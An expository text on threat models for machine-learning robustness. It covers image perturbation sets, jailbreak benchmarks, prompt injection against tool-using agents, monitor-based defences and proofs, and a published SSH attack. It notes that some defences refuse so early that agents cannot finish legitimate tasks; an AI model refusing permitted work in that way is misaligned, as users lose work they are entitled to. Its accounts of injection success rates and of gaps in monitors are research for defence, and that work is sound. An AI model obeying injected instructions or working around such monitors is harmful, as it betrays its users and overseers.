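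A network can be this invariant and still do well on ordinary tests because the data don't determine the correct label for inputs between the classes. If no two training digits of different classes lie within 0.4 of each other, a network can give a constant answer around each digit and still fit every example. It can also rely on features that happen to correlate with the label in the dataset. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, although people would hardly use it. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

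Even the limit of 8/255 is sometimes too large to keep an image's original label correct. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 network within that limit and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study they estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would score around 90% on the test. The share may depend on the network, since earlier work found that attacks on networks trained to be robust produce images that fool people more easily.

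A better distance could help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an ideal one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Under an ideal distance, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could take one labelled image from each class, find the one closest to a new image and copy its label without error. Researchers who look for better perturbation sets therefore have to settle for approximations.

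### Sets learned from data

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, derive the set from pairs of images, one clean and one altered. They train a generator, a network $g$ that takes an image and a short list of numbers $z$, called a code, and produces an altered image. The perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from codes up to a given length:

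$$\mathcal{S}(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon \,\} .$$

The limit now applies to the code, so a short code can produce fog that changes every pixel. Wong and Kolter trained a generator on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of blur, weather and digital distortion, then trained a classifier against the most damaging images in the set. The table compares its accuracy with that of other classifiers. The limit of 3.9 is the median length of the codes for real distortions, and the limit of 10.2 covers three quarters of them.

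| Training | Clean images | Worst case, limit 3.9 | Worst case, limit 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| On the distorted images themselves | 90.6% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 89.7% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Against the learned set | 94.6% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The last classifier had an advantage, because the researchers tested it on the same set used in training. Its small loss of accuracy on clean images is still notable. The result also depends on whether the generator captures real distortions. Wong and Kolter check this by measuring how closely the set can reproduce distorted images that the generator has not seen. This check reveals distortions missing from the set, but a set containing every possible image would pass it perfectly. They also check that real distortions are likely under the generator, which favours narrower sets. Neither check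 involves asking people whether the generated images keep their class.

### Perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, try to cover every image change that people cannot see. They approximate this set by feeding the original and changed images to a neural network and measuring the distance between the network's internal activations. To check this, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across several kinds of attack, the average distance correlated strongly with the share of pairs that people called different ($r = 0.94$).

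They then trained a network against changes within this distance, using photographs from 100 classes. When an attacker could choose the most damaging of five other kinds of attack for each image, the network kept 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for a network trained on $\ell_2$ changes and 0.5% for one trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes. But its accuracy fell to 2.4% against the strongest attack within the perceptual distance itself, so it is far from robust to this larger set of changes, which is closer to what the researchers wanted to describe.

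The set also leaves out visible changes that don't alter an image's class, such as the thick border around the pirated boxing match. A learned network computes the distance, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that attackers can fool such distances too. A developer who uses such a distance to decide which images count makes the threat model depend on a second system defined by a data distribution.

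### Limits that vary by input and direction

Muthukumar and colleagues use the labelled examples of other classes to decide which changes are dangerous. From each image $x$, they draw a line to examples $\tilde{x}$ of other classes and call the directions of these lines unsafe. The threat of a change $\delta$ depends on how far it goes in an unsafe direction $u$, relative to half the distance to the example there:

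$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{\tfrac12 \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2} .$$

The expression $\langle \delta, u\rangle$ is the length of $\delta$ along $u$. Suppose $x$ lies at $(0,0)$ and the only example of another class lies at $(4,0)$. A change of $(2,0)$ moves $x$ halfway to that example and has a threat of 1. Changes of $(-2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are just as long but have a threat of 0, because they don't move $x$ closer to the other class along that line. If the other example were nearer, the limit in that direction would be tighter.

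The researchers compared this measure with $\ell_\infty$ on 150 combinations of distortion and severity in ImageNet photographs. A limit on the new measure could admit most of the distortions while excluding changes from one class to another, but no $\ell_\infty$ limit did both. They also re-scored six published classifiers at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255, excluding changes with a high threat. All six scores rose, and XCiT-L12 moved from last place, with 4%, to fifth, with 17%. The exact scores are uncertain because the researchers generated ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks and then moved them into the smaller set of allowed changes. An attack designed for that set might produce lower scores.

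The measure also depends on the available examples. If the data contain no example of another class in some direction, the measure can assign a low threat value to a dangerous change in that direction.

### Shifts without an attacker

Fog, low winter sun or a new camera can change a classifier's inputs although nobody intends any harm. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift. A threat model for it needs no assumptions about goals or knowledge, but it still has to state which changes count. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of distributions that the claim covers, the quantity to keep low is

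$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x), y)\big] .$$

The maximum was inside the average when the threat was an attacker, because the attacker could choose the worst alteration for each image. Here the maximum is outside the average, because weather conditions aren't chosen separately to be the worst for each photograph. Suppose a road-sign classifier labels 98% of signs correctly in clear weather and 80% of the same signs correctly in fog. Its accuracy is at least 90% as long as no more than 44% of the photographs show fog, so a developer who claims 90% accuracy has to state the largest share of fog that the claim covers. If an attacker could decide for each sign whether to photograph it in fog, accuracy would be between 78% and 80%, depending on whether the signs misread in clear weather are also misread in fog.

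The network that performs better on average can perform worse in the worst case. Wong and Kolter also trained networks to recognise the materials in 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 kinds of lighting. A network trained on these photographs labelled 45.2% of the test material correctly, compared with 41.7% for one trained against the worst lighting in a learned set. Under the worst lighting that the largest limit allowed, the first network scored 27.1% and the second 35.4%. The first is the better choice if the lights vary by chance, and the second if somebody may adjust them to cause errors.

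The developer must also say what stays fixed, such as the correct labelling rule, which the theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues held constant. Limits on a shift need not be defined in terms of pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues, for example, allow the features that a network uses to become less informative about the class, but do not allow the features that it ignores to become more informative. A shift that made an ignored background colour a reliable clue to the class would fall outside the claim.

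### Mądry's argument

In *Robust ML*, the slides for a talk, the computer scientist Aleksander Mądry doubts that anyone can find an adequate set. He helped develop the standard method of training networks against bounded changes and considers the progress in that area good news. But he sees the lack of a proper specification as the main obstacle to robust machine learning, including robustness to data poisoning, distribution shift and altered images. A limit on $\ell_p$ distance is one attempt at a specification, and a simulator that varies the weather, the time of day and the colour of a ship's hull is a richer one. Mądry asks whether an explicit specification is possible at all. Searching for one also conflicts with the purpose of machine learning, which people use largely for tasks they cannot specify.

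Mądry proposes monitoring and auditing models instead of certifying them. People would use tools to find consistent errors and then correct the model. For example, they might find that a classifier recognises cats indoors but often misses them outdoors.

Robustness within a bounded set can be a necessary condition for correctness, even though the set isn't a complete specification. Suppose a tester chooses a set around $x$ that is small enough to contain only images of the same class. A perfect classifier gives the same answer throughout this set, so any change of answer is an error. A classifier that is robust within the set may still fail on images outside it.

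A theorem by Muthukumar and colleagues supports this reply. If one calculates their threat from the true boundaries between the classes, the true labelling rule passes the test at every input with a limit of 1, and any classifier that fails the test somewhere mislabels at least one input. The theorem doesn't locate the true boundaries, so in practice people have to look at altered images and check that they still belong to their original classes.

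The reply works better for tests than for training. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with small limits, below 0.1 on MNIST, did worse than an undefended network on images whose class had changed. Training a network to meet the necessary condition can therefore make it worse at other things correctness requires.

Monitoring avoids this problem because people judge real inputs directly, but they can correct an error only after somebody has noticed it. That may be acceptable for a classifier that keeps missing outdoor cats, but it is much less acceptable when a single deliberate attack could cause a crash. The two approaches serve different needs. Mądry's argument is strongest against treating a certificate for a norm ball as a certificate of correctness.

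### Bounded perturbations in 2026

Norm limits remain the standard way to compare defences. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, tests classifiers trained for $\ell_1$ robustness, $\ell_\infty$ robustness or robustness to a combination of three norms. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects results for 186 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests every entry with the same four attacks. The table shows the average accuracy of these classifiers and the best accuracy of any classifier trained without regard to attacks.

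| Images and limit | Classifiers | Clean images | Under attack | Best ordinary classifier, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

Part of the loss on clean images comes from comparing classifiers of different designs. When Bunzel compared the classifiers in the first row with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss fell from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

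The best classifier in the first row reaches 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. It dates from 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74%, about three points above the previous record. If people would score only about 90%, the remaining gap is closer to 15 percentage points than 25. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that closing this gap by scaling up 2024 methods would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. The problem is still unsolved even for tiny images, ten classes and changes of 3%.

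Recent work also criticises reporting only one average at one limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a curve of accuracy at every limit, which would show whether a classifier collapses just beyond 8/255. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, object that an average hides the images easiest to attack. They mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones that an attacker could probably push across a boundary, and trained a network with a standard defence. Changes of up to 8/255 then restored the original label for 91% of the planted images that the network had learned to mislabel, while an ordinary attack with the same limit succeeded on 37% of normal images. The planted images were unusual by design, so the 91% doesn't estimate the risk to a typical photograph, but it shows how far the weakest cases can be from the average.

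## Language models, which combine written rules and learned behaviour

The developers of a chatbot define what counts as correct using both written rules, as for a payroll program, and examples, as for a cat classifier. A language model learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and writes by choosing one token after another. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests.

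Developers also write rules for the assistant, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes preventing serious harm to users or others among its goals. But programmers can't code such a rule into the model the way they code the turnstile to count coins. Training only makes the model likely to follow the rule, and no one knows for certain how it will respond to an untried prompt.

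### Rules that cover every input

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that combining written rules with learned behaviour makes robustness harder to define for language models than it was for image classifiers. Whether a classifier has made an error depends on the input. "Guacamole" is the wrong answer for a photograph of a cat, but it becomes the right answer if an attacker replaces the cat with a bowl of guacamole. Researchers therefore confined attackers to norm balls.

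A rule such as "never give instructions for building explosives" applies to every input. If $F$ is the set of forbidden outputs and $V^*$ is the set of all possible texts, the two requirements are

$$f(x') = y \;\text{ for every } x' \in \mathcal{S}(x), \qquad\quad f(x) \notin F \;\text{ for every } x \in V^* .$$

The requirement for a classifier is input-dependent, because it covers the perturbation set around a particular image $x$ with label $y$. The requirement for a language model is input-independent, so there is no starting point from which to measure a distance. Any limit on the prompts would be arbitrary, because harmful instructions are just as dangerous when they come in reply to a strange prompt. Rando and colleagues conclude that no meaningful bound on the attacker exists, so researchers lack a standard test problem, like the 8/255 limit for images, on which to compare defences.

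A robustness claim that covers every possible text still has a threat model, because "every possible text" is a definite set. Such a claim is very strong and very hard to test. It also avoids a difficulty that classifiers have, since it doesn't require assuming that altered inputs keep their label. Rando and colleagues discuss the view that jailbreaks are therefore the easier problem, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context. They reply that those outputs are hard to define because the same knowledge can take many forms.

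### What counts as harmful

$F$ has no formal definition for a word like "harmful". Early testers searched the model's replies for certain phrases. Most now ask another language model to judge the replies, so a second learned system has to interpret the vague concept. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Many judging programs count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. A defence that resembles the judge, like the reply filter that Deep and colleagues tested, can get a nearly perfect score for that reason alone. Non-experts also have trouble judging replies, such as whether instructions for a bomb would work.

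The most awkward case is a trivial one, in which a user types out a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it. If the model does so, its output belongs to $F$ and the rule, taken literally, has failed, although the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues use the case to show that researchers have no common standard for which prompts count as attacks. A developer could repair the rule by forbidding only dangerous information that the prompt does not already contain, but the forbidden set would then depend on the input again, and someone would have to judge how much of each answer was already in the prompt.

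### A proved limit for every prompt

For some narrow uses, developers can prove something about all prompts at once. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider a health service whose chatbot should answer medical questions but not help with tax fraud. They pair the chatbot's language model $L$ with a smaller guide model $G$, trained only on medical text. $L$ reads the prompt $x$ and proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens. The system accepts the answer only if

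$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN}\, G(y),$$

where $L(y \mid x)$ and $G(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer, and $k$ is a number chosen by the developer. If the answer fails the test, $L$ tries again, up to $T$ times, and then the system abstains. The probability that the system gives any particular answer is therefore at most $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$. The guide never sees the prompt, so no choice of prompt can raise this limit.

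Suppose $k = 6$, $T = 1$ and the answers are 20 tokens long. If the guide gives each token of an answer about tax fraud a probability of $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, the limit for that answer is $2^{120} \times 2^{-200} = 2^{-80}$, less than one in $10^{24}$. If it gives each token of a medical answer a probability of 1/8, the answer always passes the test.

The proof works even though the set of inputs is unbounded. But its limit applies to only one exact wording of an answer, and the same advice can be worded in many ways. With 16 suitable choices for each of the 20 tokens, there would be $16^{20} = 2^{80}$ wordings, and their limits would add up to 1, which rules out nothing. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list or precisely describe the whole forbidden set, so they check the limit on a finite sample of unwanted answers. The method also depends on a narrow subject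 that a guide can learn from examples, which a general-purpose assistant doesn't have.

### Attackers who can retrain the model

Some developers publish their models' weights, the parameters set by training, so that anyone can download and change them. An attacker can then fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples. Rando and colleagues point out that allowing this would make the older problem with image classifiers pointless, since anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers. Fine-tuning matters for language models because the attacker wants dangerous knowledge that the model already has, and doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else. To test whether a model resists retraining, testers have to search the possible changes to its parameters, which often have a thousand times as many dimensions as the input.

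*Paradigms and Robustness*, a talk by an OpenAI researcher, orders threat models by this kind of access. If the attacker has the weights, the speaker says, "we probably can't do much". If the attacker can only fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer can watch what happens, but defence is still very hard. An attacker who can only send prompts cannot teach the model anything new, though the speaker knows of no watertight defence here either. The same model can therefore be robust as an online service but not as a download. For example, someone who downloads $L$ from the method of Emde and colleagues can run it without the guide.

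### Simpler objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, propose that researchers stop trying to solve the whole problem in every paper. They suggest narrow rules whose violation is easy to detect, such as a ban on slurs, which a program can find without judging harm. They also suggest training a model to keep a key secret unless the user enters a hidden phrase. Testers then know that a successful input exists, so if an attack doesn't find it, the attack was too weak. Finally, they want each harm scored separately. Some developers never trained their models to avoid reproducing copyrighted text, so a combined score that includes copyright partly measures a design choice.

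Schwinn and colleagues describe their paper as complementary to the one by Rando and colleagues, which first appeared at about the same time, and the two groups largely agree. Rando and colleagues also recommend formal, well-defined sub-problems for work that aims at scientific understanding, but they accept vaguer tests when the aim is to reveal a clear and immediate danger in a real product.

The main objection to simple objectives is that success on them may not carry over. Schwinn and colleagues recall that image classifiers built to withstand norm-bounded changes failed against simple colour changes. Testing a model alone also leaves out the filters and user monitoring that real services add. Rando and colleagues mention another reply, that researchers deliberately dropped artificial limits to study the attackers real systems face.

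*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies the broader concept of harm on a large scale. The researchers sent eight models with published weights 264 prompts on 11 kinds of harm, first unaltered and then reworked with known jailbreak methods. Language models graded the answers by a written standard, which the researchers calibrated against human judgements. The benchmark's main measure, the resilience gap, is the share of acceptable answers without an attack minus the share under attack.

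Under attack, the rate of unsafe answers across the eight models rose by an average of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. The three smaller models had an average increase of about 21 points, so the average change for the five larger ones must have been close to zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues don't know whether these models were robust, failed to understand the reworked prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like attacks. They therefore advise reading the scores alongside measures of usefulness, because a system that does nothing would also give no unsafe answers.

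The benchmark's stated scope is single text prompts from attackers who see only the replies. It excludes longer conversations, images, models that use tools, and any change to the weights. It uses a fixed set of known attacks rather than an adaptive attacker.

### Prompt injection

An agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, for example to read email, search the web or transfer money. Tools make prompt injection more dangerous, because instructions an attacker hides in an email can lead to harmful actions as well as harmful text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to the way agents handle inputs. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all enter the model as one sequence of text. Markers separate the parts, but nothing forces the model to treat the email only as information.

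Databases once had a similar problem. Programs inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command and the database would carry it out. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, explain that programmers solved this by fixing the structure of each command before adding the visitor's text. This worked because database commands follow a strict grammar. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from information, and developers train language models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

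Training the model to ignore such instructions helps, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on failures. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 on programming tasks, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

The attacker can write anything, as in a jailbreak. But Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making the agent send an email. A tester can check whether the agent sent the email without judging whether a text is harmful. Ordinary software can also detect the email and block it before it goes out.

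### Guarantees from the software around the model

Several research groups therefore base the guarantee on conventional software that surrounds the model and checks every action. They assume that an attacker may control what the model does. In the formula used for the turnstile, $S, E \models R$, the surrounding software is the machine $S$, and the language model is part of the environment $E$. The proof must hold for anything the model might do within stated limits, so nobody needs to specify or predict its learned behaviour.

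In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) do this by tracking where information comes from. Each piece of data carries a label such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from it inherits the label. The model's conversation collects the labels of everything sent into it, so whatever the model writes after reading a stranger's email counts as untrusted, whether or not the email influenced it. The software can then block untrusted text from determining, for example, where a payment goes.

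A computer-checked proof shows that this tracking works for every program in the language, including agents that write and run new code. It establishes a form of noninterference, which means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on the secrets, except that whether a program finishes may leak information about them. The researchers stress that such a guarantee holds only as far as the tracking reaches, and they found gaps at the edges of an earlier system called CaMeL. An agent built in the language withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks in a set of banking tasks. The proof doesn't rule out such failures, because it shows that the software enforces its labels, not that a developer has chosen the right policy for the task.

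### A reference agent that never obeys

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, considers noninterference too strict for many useful agents. A calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone has to reveal when its user is free. Calling an agent insecure whenever it obeys a hidden instruction would also be wrong. If an attacker's email orders the assistant to send the user's free times, the attacker learns only what a meeting request would have revealed.

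Dongol studies agents that fix a plan before they read anything untrusted. A trusted planner turns the user's request into a list of steps, and the language model carries out steps such as summarising an email. A monitor, which is an ordinary program, allows or refuses each tool call. The attacker writes the untrusted content and decides which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model follows it.

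The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted content. An agent leaks the difference between two secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ if the attacker can send it the same content in both cases and observe different results. The agent is relatively secure if, for all pairs of secrets,

$$\text{the agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{the reference agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

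The polite request counts because the attacker may send the reference agent different content to obtain the leak. Four of Dongol's examples illustrate the definition.

| Agent | What the hidden instruction asks for | What the reference agent reveals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky Summariser | the user's account number | nothing | insecure |
| Fenced Summariser | the same, but the monitor has withdrawn web access | nothing | secure |
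| Meeting Reply | the user's calendar | the calendar, to anyone who requests a meeting | secure |
| Reset Code | the calendar and a private reset code | only the calendar | insecure |

The Fenced Summariser is a special case of a general theorem. If the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, then every plan is relatively secure against an attacker who sees the agent's messages. The monitor silently blocks each injected action, so the attacker receives exactly what the reference agent would have sent. The theorem assumes that each instruction the model follows leads to a single action, and that the points at which the model follows them are fixed in advance.

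Withdrawing tools can stop an agent from completing its task. For example, an agent can't answer an email it has read if it has lost the ability to send. The definition doesn't account for this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same ability. A monitor that refuses everything makes any agent relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

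The definition can also accept a serious leak. Suppose an agent's plan is to let a correspondent guess a four-digit PIN once and to reply "right" or "wrong", but a hidden instruction makes the agent send the PIN itself. For any two PINs, some guess would make the reference agent answer differently. The definition therefore treats the reference agent as already leaking the difference between any two PINs, and it counts the agent as secure even though the attacker learns the whole PIN instead of one yes-or-no answer. Dongol describes this problem and offers a stricter definition that rejects this agent by requiring that the content sent to the reference agent not depend on the secret.

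### Messages and their timing

The Call Approval agent is the clearest example of how a verdict can depend on what the attacker sees. Alice's agent reads an email and asks her to approve the exact text of a reply. Each approval lets the agent send that text once. A hidden instruction tells the agent to send Alice's private data, and the model tries to do so just before sending the planned reply. The monitor allows the message only if the private data happen to be identical to the approved reply.

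| | Private data differ from the reply | Private data match the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected attempt to send | refused | allowed |
| Planned attempt to send | allowed | refused, because the approval has been used |
| What the attacker receives | one message with the approved reply | one message with the approved reply |
| When it arrives | at the planned step | one step earlier |

An attacker who sees only the messages and their order sees the same thing in both cases, and Dongol proves that the agent is relatively secure against this attacker. The proof covers all hidden instructions to send something, provided the model doesn't obey them forever. An attacker who also sees when each step happens learns whether the private data match the reply. The reference agent never reveals this because it always sends at the planned step, so the agent is insecure against this second attacker. Both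 results are for the same plan, monitor and model.

Dongol proves verdicts of this kind for 25 example agents, using the proof checker Isabelle. Ten are secure, nine are insecure, and six depend on a further assumption. The six include Call Approval, agents that leak only if the attacker can see refused requests, and one that is secure only if the model respects markings on untrusted text. Most of the ten "secure" verdicts cover only the one attack in the example. The agents are small test cases, so these counts don't estimate how many real products are secure.

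For an attacker who sees messages, Dongol's definition compares two runs only if the attacker receives the same number of messages between one read and the next. A real recipient could learn something from a message that arrives in only one of the runs, but this definition doesn't count that difference as a leak.

### What the proofs exclude

Dongol lists the matters that lie outside the framework:

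- attacks that make the agent do something harmful without leaking information
- systems of several agents
- side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, beyond the timing of steps
- guarantees about probabilities or amounts of information
- tools that an attacker has tampered with
- tools whose answer depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker
- mistakes by the planner, or a planner that the attacker controls
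- agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, since they have no fixed plan to compare with
- models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses

The proofs also rest on assumptions about the installation. The model must reach its tools only through the monitor, and the attacker must not see refusals unless the threat model allows it. Showing a reply to the user must have no effect that the attacker can see, such as loading an image from the attacker's website. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers doesn't count as a trusted source.

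Narisetty and colleagues state their threat model at the start because, they observe, disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. CaMeL's threat model, for example, excludes injections whose only effect is misleading text. Showing that a poisoned document leads a CaMeL agent to write a false summary therefore reveals a real danger but does not refute the designers' claim.

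When the two sides agree on the threat, experiments can help settle the matter. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company building security tools for agents, tested a defence called Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. With a small model, it reduced the success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they tried just one such attack on one weak model, and they suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. With the defence, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%. Progent also relies on a language model to write its permissions, so part of its guarantee depends on learned behaviour.

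### What remains with the model

A guarantee about actions doesn't cover the quality of the model's words. The Fenced Summariser can't send Alice's account number to anyone, but it can still give her a false summary of the email, and she may act on it. The proof takes as given Dongol's planner and the model's honest work, such as deciding whether an email is a meeting request. If either is wrong, the reference agent is wrong in the same way, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

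In some tasks, untrusted content has to influence the agent's decisions. If Alice asks her agent to read an email from a stranger and add any meeting to her calendar, the email has to determine what the agent does. Current systems ask the user to confirm such actions, but Narisetty and colleagues warn that attackers can deceive the user too, and that people who receive many requests get tired of checking them. The researchers know of no general account of which of these tasks can be made secure.

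Wang and colleagues found that common tests don't reveal this difficulty. In most of them, the user's request specifies the task completely, so a defence can score well by keeping the agent from using what it reads. They built a benchmark of tasks that require the agent to use what it reads and tried eight defences on it. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once, and some refused so early that the agent couldn't complete complex tasks.

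The software also needs a way to identify untrusted content. Most systems treat everything the user types as trusted. If Alice pastes a paragraph from a stranger's website into her request, the monitor will treat the stranger's instructions as hers, and whether the agent follows them again depends on the model.

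## Attacks outside the threat model

The stranger's instructions that Alice pastes into her request are an attack that the proofs about the monitor don't cover. More generally, a proof that a system withstands every attack in a set $A$ doesn't establish whether an attack $b$ outside $A$ will succeed.

For example, suppose one classifier calls a number positive if it is greater than −2, and another does so if it is greater than −10. For the input 0, both keep their answer under every shift of up to 1.5. A shift of 3 to the left fools the first classifier but not the second. Someone who knows only that a classifier withstands shifts of up to 1.5 can't tell whether it would also withstand a shift of 3.

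An attack may belong to $A$ even if its name doesn't appear in the proof. A proof for CIFAR-10 images that covers all changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 0.5 also covers every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 2/255, because the longest such change has an $\ell_2$ length of $\tfrac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.43$. The proof doesn't cover every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 8/255.

A proof that a system withstands the attacks in $A$ can still be a reason for optimism about $b$. If past systems that withstood those attacks usually withstood attacks like $b$ too, the next system may as well. But the proof doesn't establish this pattern, so someone has to measure it in past systems.

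### Three different failures

Suppose a developer claims that a classifier keeps at least 90% accuracy against all changes of $\ell_2$ length up to 1.5. As evidence, the developer reports a test in which an attack program could reduce accuracy only to 92%. A critic might find any of the following.

| The critic's finding | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| Changes within the limit reduce accuracy to 30% | The claim is false |
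| A bug kept the attack program from searching properly | The test was too weak, and the claim may be true or false |
| Tilting the photographs reduces accuracy to 30% | The claim never covered tilting, and may still be true |

People might say the critic "broke" the classifier in all of these cases, but they call for different responses. If the claim was false, the developer has to withdraw it or repair the classifier. If the test was weak, the developer has to run a better one. If the photographs were tilted, the developer has to decide whether tilting matters for the intended use.

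Weak tests often make false robustness claims look true, as Nasr and colleagues showed for language models. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network on handwritten digits to withstand $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes, using attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image increases the loss fastest. The network learned to give these attacks misleading gradients, a fault called gradient masking, and so appeared robust to $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ changes. Attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. These attacks made the kinds of changes the network was trained to withstand, so the problem was a weak test rather than a gap in the threat model.

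If an attacker defeats a system with a proven guarantee, the proof contains an error, the real system differs from the one in the proof, or the attack lies outside the threat model. The last two can be hard to tell apart, because a proof describes both the system and what the attacker can do to it.

### What an outside attack shows

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who attack a defence to stay within its stated threat model, and count only attacks that do so as breaks. This rule follows from their demand that claims be falsifiable, because when researchers state exactly what would refute a claim, others should judge it by that standard.

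An attack outside the threat model can refute the common belief among users that a system with one kind of robustness is safe in general, even though it doesn't refute the stated claim. Carlini and colleagues value such attacks for what they reveal about a defence's practical use, and cite researchers who stated that their attacks fell outside a defence's threat model.

The rule protects a robustness claim only when the claim is stated with its limits. Suppose a company proves that its product is robust to tiny changes, then advertises it as "secure against adversarial images". The advertisement leaves out the limits and so makes a much broader claim, which a realistic attack refutes. The company can't dismiss that attack as out of scope. Developers might still benefit from choosing narrow threat models, but anyone can question whether a narrow claim was worth making without having to break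 the defence.

### A capability missing from a proof

System administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to distant computers over an encrypted connection. In 2002, Bellare and colleagues mathematically analyzed how SSH encrypts messages. They found a theoretical weakness in the standard version and proved that several slightly modified versions were secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2009, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson's *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* described an attack that recovers parts of messages encrypted with the standard version or with one of the versions that Bellare and colleagues had proved secure.

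Each SSH packet begins with a 32-bit number that gives its length, followed by the message and random padding. The sender encrypts all of this, including the length, and adds a tag that lets the server detect tampering. The server can't check the tag until the whole packet has arrived, so it first decrypts the length to find out how much data to wait for.

The attack exploits this order. The encryption method, called CBC mode, works on blocks of, say, 16 bytes, and combines each block of the message with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it. The attacker records an encrypted block $c$ that contains something secret, and later sends it to the server as the beginning of a new packet. Let $D(c)$ be the result of running the cipher backwards on $c$, let $u$ be the block that came before $c$ originally, and let $v$ be the block that comes before it now. The secret text $p$ and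 the text $q$ that the server now obtains are

$$p = u \oplus D(c), \qquad q = v \oplus D(c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = q \oplus u \oplus v .$$

The attacker has seen $u$ and $v$ on the network and only needs $q$. The server treats the first 32 bits of $q$ as a packet length. The attacker sends random blocks one at a time and counts how many the server accepts before checking the tag and reporting an error. The count reveals the length, which the attacker uses in the formula to recover 32 bits of the secret.

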